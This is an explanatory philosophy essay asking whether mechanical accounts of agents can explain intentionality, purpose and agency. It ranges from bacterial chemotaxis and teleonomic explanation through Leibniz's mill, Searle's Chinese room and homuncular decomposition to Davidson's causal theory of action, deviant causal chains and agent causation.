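# Can a mechanical account of agents explain attention, purpose and agency?

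## What it means to explain an agent mechanically

A mechanical account of an agent explains what the agent does by describing its parts, what each part does, and how they fit together. This is how physiologists explain a knee jerk and engineers explain a thermostat. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such an account can cover everything that matters about an agent, including what it attends to, what it is trying to do, and whether it acts or is merely moved. Biologists and engineers have since joined the debate. A single bacterium provides a simple example of what they disagree about.

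### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre long, swims by turning several long helical filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. Protons flowing into the cell drive each motor at about a hundred turns a second, according to *A Multi-Scale Approach to Modeling E. coli Chemotaxis*. When all the motors turn counter-clockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight path, called a "run". When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles" in place until it points in a new, more or less random direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives averages, for a cell without any stimulus, of about one second per run, a tenth of a second per tumble and 35 micrometres covered per run. Without a stimulus, the cell therefore follows a random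 walk with no preferred direction.

Sugar biases the walk through a chain of chemical reactions. A molecule of galactose, for example, sticks to a binding protein in the cell's outer layers, and the pair attaches to a receptor that spans the inner membrane. The receptor changes shape, which slows CheA, an enzyme on its inner side. CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, and CheY carrying a phosphate makes the motors turn clockwise. More sugar therefore means less CheY with phosphate, fewer tumbles and longer runs. In Segall's Caltech thesis, *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli*, the motors took an average of only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to respond after a chemical reached the cell.

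With this chain alone, a cell in sweet surroundings would keep running in whatever direction it pointed. A slower process prevents that. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptor, the enzyme CheB removes them, and extra methyl groups restore the activity that the sugar suppressed. In a steady concentration, the cell therefore returns to its usual rate of tumbling. But methylation lags behind changes in the sugar concentration. Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015), in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, describe this lag as a short-term memory, in which the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, the sugar on the receptor reflects the current concentration, and the receptor's activity depends on both.

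Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, found that the cells' memory extends back about four seconds. The cells gave the most recent second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative one, and responded to the difference. Mutants without CheR and CheB weighted the last second much as normal cells do but did not compare it with what came before. Other figures are longer. Krembel and colleagues put the timescale of methylation at seconds for weak stimuli and minutes for strong ones, and *Bacterial chemotaxis considering memory effects* (2025) uses tens of seconds. Old readings must eventually stop being useful, because random jostling by water molecules can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

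The cell sets off in random directions and never steers, but the runs that happen to lead up the gradient last longer.

### What "it is looking for food" adds

Howard Berg, a Harvard biologist who worked out much of this by tracking single cells, also used less austere language. In *Motile Behavior of Bacteria* (2000), he wrote that the cell can "decide whether life is getting better or worse", and in Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim* he called *E. coli* an optimist. He evidently did not see these phrases as alternatives to the chemical explanation.

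On one view, such phrases are shorthand. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) contrasts "algorithmic" explanations, which go step by step and mention no purpose, with "teleonomic" ones, which explain partly by citing a purpose. Its example is the heart. An algorithmic account would fill a book, with chapters on fluid flow, muscle chemistry and nerves, while the teleonomic account is that the heart is for pumping blood. The shorter account leaves out detail, but it is often enough, and it prompts hypotheses. It can also mislead. Biologists once held that worker bees exist to serve the queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her.

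"Looking for food" carries the same risk, because experiments can test whether food is what the cell seeks. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it metabolises extensively. On that evidence the cell follows certain molecules, whatever their food value. Krembel and colleagues relied on this when they set up a gradient of a compound that the cells cannot use. Colonies with the normal receptor still spread about twice as far up the gradient as down it. But Adler's result does not hold for every substance. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, review later work in which *E. coli* did swim towards glycerol, one of the foods that had failed to attract it in Adler's tests, and in which its movement towards oxygen depended on consuming the oxygen.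 For some substances, then, the cell's metabolic state does influence its motors. Describing the cell as looking for food raised a good question, but answering it required studying the cell's parts.

The sentence also implies a standard of success. A cell climbing towards a useless chemical can go through the same steps as a cell climbing towards a nutrient. The first climb is a mistake if the cell is looking for food, but if there is only a chain of reactions, nothing has gone wrong, because the reactions ran as such reactions do. Philosophers call this possibility of going right or wrong *normativity*, and bare physical events are usually thought to lack it.

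### The terms of the dispute

A *mechanism* consists of parts and their activities, organised so that they produce a behaviour of the whole. The receptor, CheA, CheY, methylating enzymes and motors make up a mechanism for climbing gradients. We find a mechanism by *decomposition*, which means dividing the system into parts and saying what each part does. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, for instance, divides the system into receptors, a circuit of proteins inside the cell, and motors. A part's *function* is what it is for, as the heart's function is to pump blood.

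A good decomposition lets us predict what happens when someone interferes with a part. Krembel and colleagues replaced the four methylation sites of one receptor in all sixteen possible combinations. With all four sites intact, the cells responded over a range of concentrations spanning nearly four powers of ten. Each site removed narrowed that range by about one power of ten on average, and cells with no sites left spread equally in both directions. This is strong evidence that the sites do what the account claims. Where to draw the lines between parts is a separate question. Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that models separating swimming from metabolism have predicted the cell's behaviour very accurately. But these models assumed the separation, and the findings on glycerol and oxygen count against it.

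*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. It covers more than intending to do something. Describing the bacterium in terms of memory and signals already comes close to attributing intentionality to it, since a memory is normally *of* something and a signal is normally a signal *that* something is so. It is disputed whether methyl groups on a receptor are about the sugar present four seconds earlier or merely correlate with it.

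*Agency* is the capacity to act rather than merely be moved, and an agent is a being that has it. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* contrasts an agent with a billiard ball, which moves because another ball hit it. There is little agreement beyond this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard theory on which a being acts when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. A bacterium probably has no desires or beliefs, so on that theory it probably does not act. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a less demanding "minimal agency", which requires only a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. They count bacteria as agents. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, thinks part of the problem is that philosophers usually start from deliberate human action, which makes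 it hard for them to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency.

Finally, a goal can belong to a system in two ways. An *assigned purpose* is an end that the system serves for someone else. An *own purpose* belongs to the system itself, so the success or failure is the system's own. If an engineer altered *E. coli* to swim towards a pollutant and break it down, cleaning the water would be an assigned purpose. Finding food looks like a better candidate for an own purpose, because the cell starves if it doesn't find any.

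### Mechanism without reduction

*Reduction*, a stronger claim than any so far, is the view that facts about the whole are nothing over and above facts about the parts and their relations. Critics of mechanical accounts often attack reduction, and defenders often reply that decomposition has succeeded, but that success does not establish reduction.

Someone can accept every step of the bacterium's chemistry and still reject reduction. The chemistry explains why the cell drifts up the gradient. Whether climbing towards a useless chemical is a mistake is a separate question, and it may not have a factual answer. If it does, the answer may depend on things that no list of the cell's parts would include, such as what happened to its ancestors or how an observer chooses to describe it. The reductionist can reply that a mechanical account should include these things too. That may be right, but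 it needs an argument beyond an explanation of how CheY works.

Bourrat and Barron think that every higher-level phenomenon in biology can in principle be reduced to lower-level ones, but they deny that every useful explanation must therefore go down to the molecules. *Mind Everywhere*, which argues for using goal-directed models alongside mechanistic ones, makes a similar point by asking why anyone would stop at molecules, and whether models of quantum foam would help to design medicines. These arguments concern which explanations are useful, so a strict reductionist could accept them without changing their view of what exists.

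### Causal and constitutive explanation

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a *causal explanation* of how something came about or what keeps it going, and a *constitutive explanation* of what it is to be that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from work on personal autonomy. Nearly everyone can agree with the causal claim that people need relationships with others to grow up autonomous. The philosopher Andrea Westlund goes further, making the constitutive claim that being responsive to others is part of what autonomy *is*. Evidence about childhood could settle the causal claim but leave Westlund's open.

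Methylation likewise explains how the bacterium comes to spend its time where the sugar is, but it does not settle whether a thing that does this is an agent, or what would make it one. A critic who complains that the agent is missing from the circuit diagram is usually asking this constitutive question, which a more detailed diagram will not answer. However, a diagram that contains no definition of agency may still explain the behaviour.

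A causal answer can also be a constitutive one, and many defenders of mechanical accounts hope that it is. On the standard theory, an event is an action if and only if the agent's mental states caused it in the right way. This is a claim about what actions are, stated entirely in causal terms. If it is correct, the right kind of causal account fully explains what acting consists in. Its opponents include philosophers who take an agent's power to bring things about as basic and deny that any chain of events could constitute it.

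### Final causes

The question goes back at least to Aristotle, who counted among a thing's causes its end, or "final cause", meaning what it exists or happens for. He criticised Democritus for explaining nature by necessity alone. He granted that teeth form and fall out by necessity, but argued that they also do so for an end. He thought nature could have ends without deliberating, so no planner was needed. In the seventeenth century, philosophers removed final causes from physics. Francis Bacon complained that the search for them had held up the search for physical causes, René Descartes thought God's purposes were beyond human discovery, and Thomas Hobbes described the heart as a spring and the nerves as strings. Living things were harder to explain this way, and late in the eighteenth century Immanuel Kant still doubted that anyone would ever explain a blade of grass as Newton had explained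 the planets. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection later gave biologists a way to explain apparent design without a designer, but they went on saying what hearts are for. Many now insist that they mean only that organisms behave *as if* they had goals. In psychology and everyday life, people never stopped using final causes, and they still ordinarily explain why someone crossed the road by saying what that person wanted on the other side.

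### Two machines

A target-seeking torpedo is the classic engineered example. It picks up the sound of a ship and steers by *negative feedback*, which means it measures how far off course it is and uses that measurement to reduce the error. Unlike the bacterium, it can steer. But sinking the ship is the navy's goal, and the torpedo destroys itself in achieving it.

The other machine is a *language-model agent*. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, repeatedly adjusting the numbers to raise the probability of the fragments that actually come next. They then train it on tasks, using scores from people, other models or automatic tests to adjust the numbers so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. To turn the model into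 an agent, a surrounding program gives it a task and tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. Whenever the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the program stops it.

The language-model agent is harder to classify than the torpedo. Its developers chose the scoring and a user sets the task, which suggests that its purposes are assigned. Yet nobody wrote down the steps it takes, and it is far more natural to describe its behaviour in terms of plans and beliefs than a torpedo's. The accounts of agency already mentioned lead to different conclusions about it. If having beliefs means being predictable as a believer, there is no obvious reason it couldn't have them. If having beliefs requires inner states of the right kind, the question is open.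 Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to have a metabolism that maintains itself, which no language-model agent has.

### The positions

Critics object to mechanical accounts of agents for different reasons. Some argue that meaning can't be found among parts that push and signal, however finely one divides them. Others argue that an account in which events merely cause other events leaves out the agent and its reasons. Another objection is that using or suffering force changes a person, and a description in terms of pushes misses that change.

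Those who reply to them also disagree among themselves. One group argues that feedback, natural selection and learning produce real purposes that nobody designed. Another accepts that such purposes exist, but only in living things, because of their *self-maintenance*, meaning that an organism's parts produce and preserve the conditions on which they depend. On this view, a machine serves only the purposes of others. A third group, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, explains purpose through the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them.

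They disagree most sharply on three questions: whether attention is itself a mechanism or something that a mechanism can at most support, whether taking a system apart reveals its purposes or only how it pursues them, and what would have to be true of a machine for its purposes to be its own.

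## The objection that meaning cannot be found among the parts

Some philosophers have argued that no description of parts acting on one another, however detailed, will ever contain a thought or a perception. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the best-known form of this argument in *Monadology*, which he began in 1714. He asked the reader to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that work upon one another", and nothing to explain a perception.

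Leibniz used "perception" to mean a state in which one thing represents many, and he thought such a state need not be conscious. His subject is therefore close to intentionality, the property of being about something.

### What the mill argument needs

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a machine perceives, then the sizes, shapes and motions of its parts explain how it perceives.
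2. Sizes, shapes and motions never explain a perception.
3. So no machine perceives.

Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, which he called a simple substance or monad. Lodge points out in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* that the imagined walk through the mill adds no premise to the argument. The walk vividly illustrates how little is available to a mechanical explanation.

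The first premise rests on a principle that Leibniz already held in 1669, that a body has only the properties that follow from its nature. Lodge thinks most of Leibniz's opponents would have accepted it. John Locke accepted it for matter's natural properties, but allowed that God might have added a power of thought to some matter.

The second premise is harder to defend, because failing to see how something works is often just ignorance. Leibniz himself wrote in a 1702 reply to the French philosopher Pierre Bayle that being unable to conceive of something does not prove it impossible unless one can show where it conflicts with reason. He does not show where the conflict lies in the passage about the mill, and Duncan remarks in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that it is unclear how the argument works. Lodge reports that, on Duncan's reading, Leibniz relies on the reader's sense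 that no arrangement of shapes and motions could account for a perception.

Lodge looks for a firmer argument in Leibniz's other writings. Several of them treat matter as purely passive and perceiving as an activity, so no arrangement of matter could perceive. This argument depends on a conception of matter that physicists have abandoned. Leibniz also held that matter could not naturally attract other matter, as Newton's gravity seemed to require, because nobody could explain such attraction mechanically. Physicists accepted the attraction and changed their conception of matter.

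Lodge thinks the more likely reason in *Monadology* itself is unity. A perception brings many things together in one, whereas a machine is always a collection. Someone who sees green and smells cabbage at once does seem to have one experience, but it does not follow that whatever has the experience lacks parts. Kant later distinguished the unity of experience from the unity of the thing that has it, and anyone who accepts that distinction will want a further argument that the thing has no parts.

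Leibniz made a stronger argument in another letter to Bayle, where he compared thought with the image in a mirror. However accurate the image is, the mirror perceives nothing, so correspondence alone is not perception. By the same argument, the bacterium does not perceive sugar merely because its methyl groups correspond to the sugar concentration of a few seconds ago.

### Aboutness as the mark of the mental

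In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano turned this contrast into a general thesis. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* he claimed that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object, and that no physical phenomenon is. For example, people always hope for something or judge that something is so. The object need not exist. A person can look for a golden mountain although there isn't one, but can touch a mountain only if it exists.

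Both halves of the thesis have apparent exceptions. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle counted beliefs, desires and intentions as directed at things, but not undirected anxiety or depression. Many physical things, such as maps, road signs and novels, also seem to be about something.

The usual answer to the second exception is that a map of Paris is about the city only because people made it to show the city and use it that way. Philosophers call this borrowed aboutness *derived* intentionality, and they call the kind that does not depend on an outside reader *original* intentionality. Purposes divide in the same way, into those assigned to a thing and those that are its own. Searle thought we say that a thermostat "perceives" the temperature because our tools are extensions of our own purposes, and that nothing about the thermostat follows from our saying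 so.

Given that distinction, Brentano's thesis becomes the claim that only minds have original intentionality. To conclude that machines have no minds, one also needs a reason to think that no machine could have original intentionality. Searle offered such a reason for machines that merely run programs.

### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because the group had supplied it with general information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle called their general position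 "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind.

To test it, he imagined doing the computer's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to send back. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he sends back answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

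Searle then imagined the same people also sending him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To an outsider, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes Searle's argument. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false. In 1984 he drew a wider conclusion from the same case, that no program is enough for a mind, because programs operate on the form of symbols, minds have thoughts with meanings, and form alone is not enough for meaning. He held that any meaning a computer's symbols appear to have is in the minds of the people who write the program and read the results.

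Unlike Leibniz, Searle thought that brains are machines that think. He denied that anything thinks merely because it runs a program. He attributed understanding to the physical and chemical powers of the brain, and left open whether other materials could have the same powers, much as one might ask whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he did not say what these powers are. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks they lie in the pattern of connections between brain cells, which a program might reproduce.

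### What a whole can do that its parts cannot

Leibniz assumed that whatever is in a composite thing can come only from its simple ingredients. If this means that a whole has no property that its parts lack, it is false, since a clock tells the time although none of its gears does. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who replied to Searle in 1990, made the same point about the brain by noting that no neuron in it understands English. They also described a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong because he is moving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light.

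Someone walking through a greatly enlarged chess computer would find only switches, yet the switches are enough for playing chess. A defender of Leibniz can reply that an engineer with complete plans could work out that the machine plays chess, whereas nobody knows how to work out from any plans that a machine perceives. This difference is real, but it has at least two possible explanations. Perception may be something further that the parts do not supply. Or we may know what counts as playing chess but have no agreed account of what counts as perceiving, in which case we could not tell by inspecting the parts whether they produce it. Leibniz's mill does not help us choose between these explanations, because it shows only that meaning is not visible at the level of the parts, and the parts could still be sufficient for it.

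The most common reply to the Chinese room, known as the "systems reply", uses the same reasoning. On this view, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the system that understands Chinese also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, do the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand any Chinese, even the word for "hamburger". Searle argued that the system couldn't understand Chinese either, because it would be just a part of him.

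That last step is doubtful, because a part can do things that the whole person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that when someone catches a cricket ball, parts of their brain may solve equations that the catcher could not. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy agreed that the man who has memorised the rules does not understand Chinese, but said that the process he carries out may, if it meets certain other conditions. David Cole adds that the room's answers to questions in Chinese would not describe Searle's breakfast or express his opinions. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle.

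None of this shows that the system understands. Searle complained that his critics had no evidence for it except correct answers, and that by such a loose standard the stomach might understand things too, since digestion can be described as processing information. The comparison is unfair, because nobody can hold a conversation with a stomach, and an interpreter who tried to read its contents as Chinese would have to invent the answers. But it is fair to ask what, apart from the conversation, would make the system's symbols mean anything.

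One suggestion is that symbols get their meaning from a connection with the world. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for hamburgers might be about hamburgers because hamburgers regularly caused it. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, but to him they are just more shapes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this proves only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong sort of connection, and leaves open whether another sort would work.

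Searle also considered a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He pictured a man working a set of water pipes, with valves for synapses, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he relies here on Leibniz's intuition about the mill. The man now only helps the pipes to operate, so the case rests less on his failure to understand than on our sense that waterworks don't understand anything. In reply, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that responded exactly as the cells had. You would presumably go on talking as before. If Searle is right, your words would at some point stop meaning anything to you, and nobody listening could tell.

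Today's language models converse about far more than restaurants. This does not by itself refute Searle, who granted the room perfect answers from the start, but it makes his conclusion harder to accept. The encyclopedia suggests that if systems used language as well as people do in every context, "real" understanding would be something that no test could detect and that made no difference to anything. Searle's comparison with English still has some force, since he can tell from his own case that he understands it, but this gives the rest of us no way to check whether anyone else understands.

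### Dividing an agent into simpler agents

Putting a smaller recogniser in the head does not explain how a person recognises a face, because the smaller one needs explaining in turn. In the 1970s and 1980s the American philosophers Daniel Dennett and William Lycan argued that a series of such inner agents is harmless if each is less intelligent than the one it helps to explain. The theorist divides the agent into sub-agents with simpler jobs, then divides those again, until the last ones only switch on and off. A machine can do that, so no intelligence remains to be explained.

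Suppose a woman on a railway platform recognises her friend Maria. In a simplified scheme, four sub-agents share the work. One finds the faces in the scene, another turns each face into a list of measurements, a third compares this list with stored lists, and a fourth retrieves the name that goes with the closest match. None of them can recognise a friend. The comparer only subtracts the numbers in one list from those in another, adds up the differences and checks whether the total is below a limit. It divides into a subtractor, an adder and a checker, whose jobs have nothing to do with faces. If the numbers are in binary, the subtractor divides into units that receive two or three on-off signals and switch on for some combinations of them, which an electrical relay can do.

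At the level of the whole person, the woman's state is about Maria, and it would be mistaken if the person on the platform were Maria's twin. Considered alone, the comparer has no particular connection to Maria, since it would work the same way on measurements of fingerprints or wines, and the switches could be in a pocket calculator. But considered in its place, each part still has some connection to her. A particular switch is on because Maria's eyes are a certain distance apart, and its being on helps cause the greeting. So aboutness is not missing at any level, though at any level it fades when a part is considered apart from its surroundings.

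Dennett and Lycan took this as a sign that intentionality comes in degrees, with a little of it quite far down. A critic can reply that the states of the woman's parts are about something only because we describe them in words like "measurement" and "match". The same division into parts would fit an automatic passport gate, whose output may be about a traveller only for the border officers. The division cannot settle this dispute, but it does show that recognising a face requires no inner recogniser, which removes one reason for thinking that a mechanism could not do it. Something else must make the woman's state about Maria for the woman herself, perhaps her dealings with Maria or, on some theories, a history of natural selection.

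The division also explains why the Chinese room is so persuasive. Searle used a man who understands English to do work that switches could do, and readers notice a man's failure to understand Chinese more than they would notice a switch's. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, objected that readers naturally take the point of view of whoever carries out the steps, and so overlook the system as a whole.

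### Hart's dialogue and its critics

The American philosopher and theologian David Bentley Hart has recently defended a view closer to Leibniz's than to Searle's in *All Things Are Full of Gods* (2024), a conversation among Greek gods. In *The Irreducible*, an extract published in The Lamp, Psyche picks a rose after some hesitation and concludes that deliberation, meaning and the unity of consciousness cannot come from matter as mechanists conceive it. Hephaistos, the god of the forge, defends the division into simpler parts. He calls himself the result of countless tiny and essentially mindless processes, "an axon here, a flicker of electricity there".

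Psyche's main argument is that the sciences, by their method, describe things from the outside, in terms any observer could check. They deliberately exclude how things are for the subject, and that is what consciousness is. She concludes that more data about the brain will only add to the list of correlations that need explaining, and she regards this as a point of logic that no discovery could overturn. When Hephaistos suggests that unified consciousness might be an illusion produced by many partial representations, she asks how there could be an illusion without a unified consciousness for it to appear to.

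Hephaistos replies that things often seem irreducible only because of the current state of inquiry. This is too weak to answer a claim about logic, but he also asks whether the subjective and the objective might be two sides of one physical reality. Psyche admits that the difference between them does not by itself rule this out, and she promises further arguments. Her concession matters because an outside description can omit the subject's point of view without implying that the subject has none. For example, a complete account of a toothache doesn't hurt, but that isn't evidence that it fails to describe the toothache.

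Hart has a separate argument about language, which Charles Carman describes sympathetically in *One to Zero* (The New Atlantis, 2025). A repetitive string of letters can easily be compressed into a short rule, but it carries little meaning. In *Anna Karenina*, Hart holds, the sequence of letters is "utterly random" from a quantitative point of view, while the meaning grows more definite with every page. If so, programs that look for patterns in sequences would not find meaning there. But the letters in a novel are not random, and language models depend on their regularity. Ordinary compression software shrinks novels to well under half their size, and in 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, against nearly five for letters drawn at random.

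Hart's comparison with an abacus does not depend on the premise. The beads stand for numbers only to the person using them, and he thinks the same is true of the words a language model moves around. But a language-model agent that searches for a file, opens the wrong one and tries again has at least some interaction with files, whereas an abacus has none with the things its user is counting. Hart needs to explain why such interaction could never give the agent's symbols a meaning apart from its users.

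## The objection that the agent and its reasons disappear

If a mechanism can have beliefs and desires that are really about something, a woman's beliefs and desires might cause her arm to move much as a thermostat's reading causes a boiler to start. Some philosophers object that nobody does anything in such a sequence, because one event leads to another and the woman is only the place where they happen. Others object that the sequence leaves out what a reason is, since a reason counts in favour of an action and does not merely come before it. Both objections apply to the most widely held theory of action, which is itself causal.

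### Beliefs and desires as causes

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what distinguishes raising one's arm from the arm merely going up, as it might when somebody tickles a sleeper. Descartes and Hume thought that a movement is an action when a desire or an act of will causes it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the modern version of this answer in 1963, and it became the standard theory.

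Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, in *Action*, illustrate Davidson's account of reasons with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson claimed that such a desire and belief together show what the agent saw in the action and also cause it. He needed the causal claim because people have reasons they don't act on. Suppose that Larry also wants a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut and not for the soda, Davidson argued, the difference can only be that the desire for a haircut caused him to go. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to explain the difference in some other way, a demand known as "Davidson's challenge".

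Davidson identified actions with movements of the body. If a man flips a switch, turning on the light and alerting a burglar he knows nothing about, he makes one movement that has three descriptions. The movement is intentional under the description "flipping the switch" but not under "alerting the burglar". Alerting the burglar is still something he does, because the movement is intentional under at least one description. Most later theorists add intentions to desires and beliefs as causes of action. Michael Bratman pointed out that a person can want clean teeth and believe he needs a dentist to get them, yet stay at home until he intends to go.

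### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself described the best-known difficulty in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They give him a reason to drop the man and cause the movement that does it, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call the route from his desire to his movement a *deviant causal chain*. Because of such cases, the standard theory requires beliefs and desires to cause the movement "in the right way", and its defenders have to explain what that way is.

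One proposal is that nothing may come between the mind and the movement. Alfred Mele, for example, suggested that forming an intention must be the immediate cause of the action. This excludes the case of the climber, whose fright came in between. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between any intention and the movement of a hand, so the theory still has to allow these steps while excluding the climber's fright.

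Other philosophers require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A man who meant to let go would open his fingers wider if the rope were sticky, and would do something else if he noticed that the rope was latched to his hips. The frightened climber's hands would do neither. Harry Frankfurt similarly thought that theorists should ask whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, rather than focus on what precedes it. Mechanists should welcome this view, because machines such as torpedoes can also guide their movement by continual correction.

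Sensitivity may not be enough, however. In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby mentions a neuroscientist who intervenes between a man's trying to raise his arm and the arm's going up. If anyone raises the arm, the scientist does. But if the scientist monitors the man's intentions from moment to moment and moves the arm to suit them, the movement is as sensitive to those intentions as it could be. A defender of the theory might reply that such an obedient scientist is merely a kind of artificial limb, which the man uses to raise his arm. But the scientist, unlike a nerve, could refuse at any moment, and it is hard to say why that should matter without already knowing what it is for someone to raise his own arm.

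In an easier case of Davidson's, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman acted, since he fired on purpose, but he did not kill the victim intentionally. We can account for this by saying that an agent brings about a result intentionally only if it happens roughly as the agent planned. That does not help with the climber, because people normally let go of things without any plan for how to do it.

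Davidson doubted that anyone could complete the analysis. Alvin Goldman, another causal theorist, thought that finding the right way was a task for empirical science. Physiologists can discover how human intentions normally produce movements. But a creature with a quite different nervous system might also act, so describing the human route would not explain what makes any such route the right one.

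### Where the agent went

Some philosophers think deviant chains point to a deeper problem. In 1986 the American philosopher Thomas Nagel asked readers to view the world from outside, as a flux of events and states caused only by other events and states. On this view, everything anyone does is part of "a larger course of events" that merely happens. Philosophers call this the *disappearing agent* problem, because a person who looks for her own actions in this picture finds only events.

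David Velleman raised a narrower version of this objection in 1992. He thought the standard theory was adequate for some behaviour, such as when an addict injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist, or when a man says afterwards, "It was my resentment speaking, not I". In these cases beliefs and desires cause the behaviour, but the person does not fully take part. Velleman concluded that citing beliefs and desires cannot explain what taking part is, so the theorist still has the problem of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

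Mele replied that Velleman's agent has shrunk, not disappeared. The addict does inject the heroin, but she lacks self-control, and a theory of action need not also be a theory of wholehearted action. This seems right but incomplete. Hornsby agrees that the addict is an agent, but concludes that if the standard theory leaves out any agent, it leaves out all of them. Her example of ordinary action is a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper before catching the bus. The woman expresses no deep values and hardly deliberates, but nothing is wrong with her agency.

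Hornsby traces the problem to a way of looking at action that she finds in Hume. Hume had learned from anatomists that the will moves a limb indirectly, by acting on nerves and "animal spirits", a fluid then thought to run through the nerves. He inferred that we have the power to move these spirits but not our limbs. Hornsby thinks this conclusion is absurd, and that better science would not have prevented it. She imagines Jane, who receives a detailed account of the nerve impulses that precede an arm movement, with no mention of the organism in which they occur. Jane can understand how a limb comes to move. But nothing inside a skull has an arm to raise, so she cannot identify any of these events as somebody's raising an arm.

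Jane's difficulty, like that of the visitor to Leibniz's mill, may come from the description she receives and not from anything missing in what it describes. A mechanist can add the rest of the body and its surroundings to the description. Hornsby would welcome the addition, but she thinks an account that includes a human being is no longer only about events and states. She and the mechanist therefore disagree about whether the human being is anything over and above the events, which is a question about reduction.

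### Three ways to bring the agent back

Velleman's solution was to look for a mental state that plays the agent's role in deliberation, which is to weigh motives and add force to the one that the reasons favour. He proposed that this state is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person can step back from a craving and ask whether to act on it, but she cannot step back from the desire to follow reasons in the same way, because asking whether there is a reason to follow it would already be an exercise of it. Since she cannot disown this desire, its contribution to her behaviour counts as her own.

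This solution stays within the standard theory and needs no inner person, since a desire is far simpler than the agent whose behaviour it helps to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele objected that agents deliberate and decide while desires do neither, so a desire can play the agent's role only metaphorically. Velleman can answer that he meant only the agent's causal role. Hornsby objects more generally that if agents cannot be found in a flux of states and events, adding another state will not put them there. This is a good objection if Nagel's problem is real, but it has no force against someone who, like Mele, thinks the standard theory never left the agent out.

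On a second view, the cause of an action is the agent herself, a lasting thing, rather than an event or state within her. Roderick Chisholm and Richard Taylor defended this view, called *agent causation*, in the 1960s. C. D. Broad had already objected in 1952 that it makes the timing of an action mysterious. A woman who raises her arm at noon has existed all morning, so her existence does not explain why the arm went up then. If we add that she decided at noon, the cause again seems to be an event.

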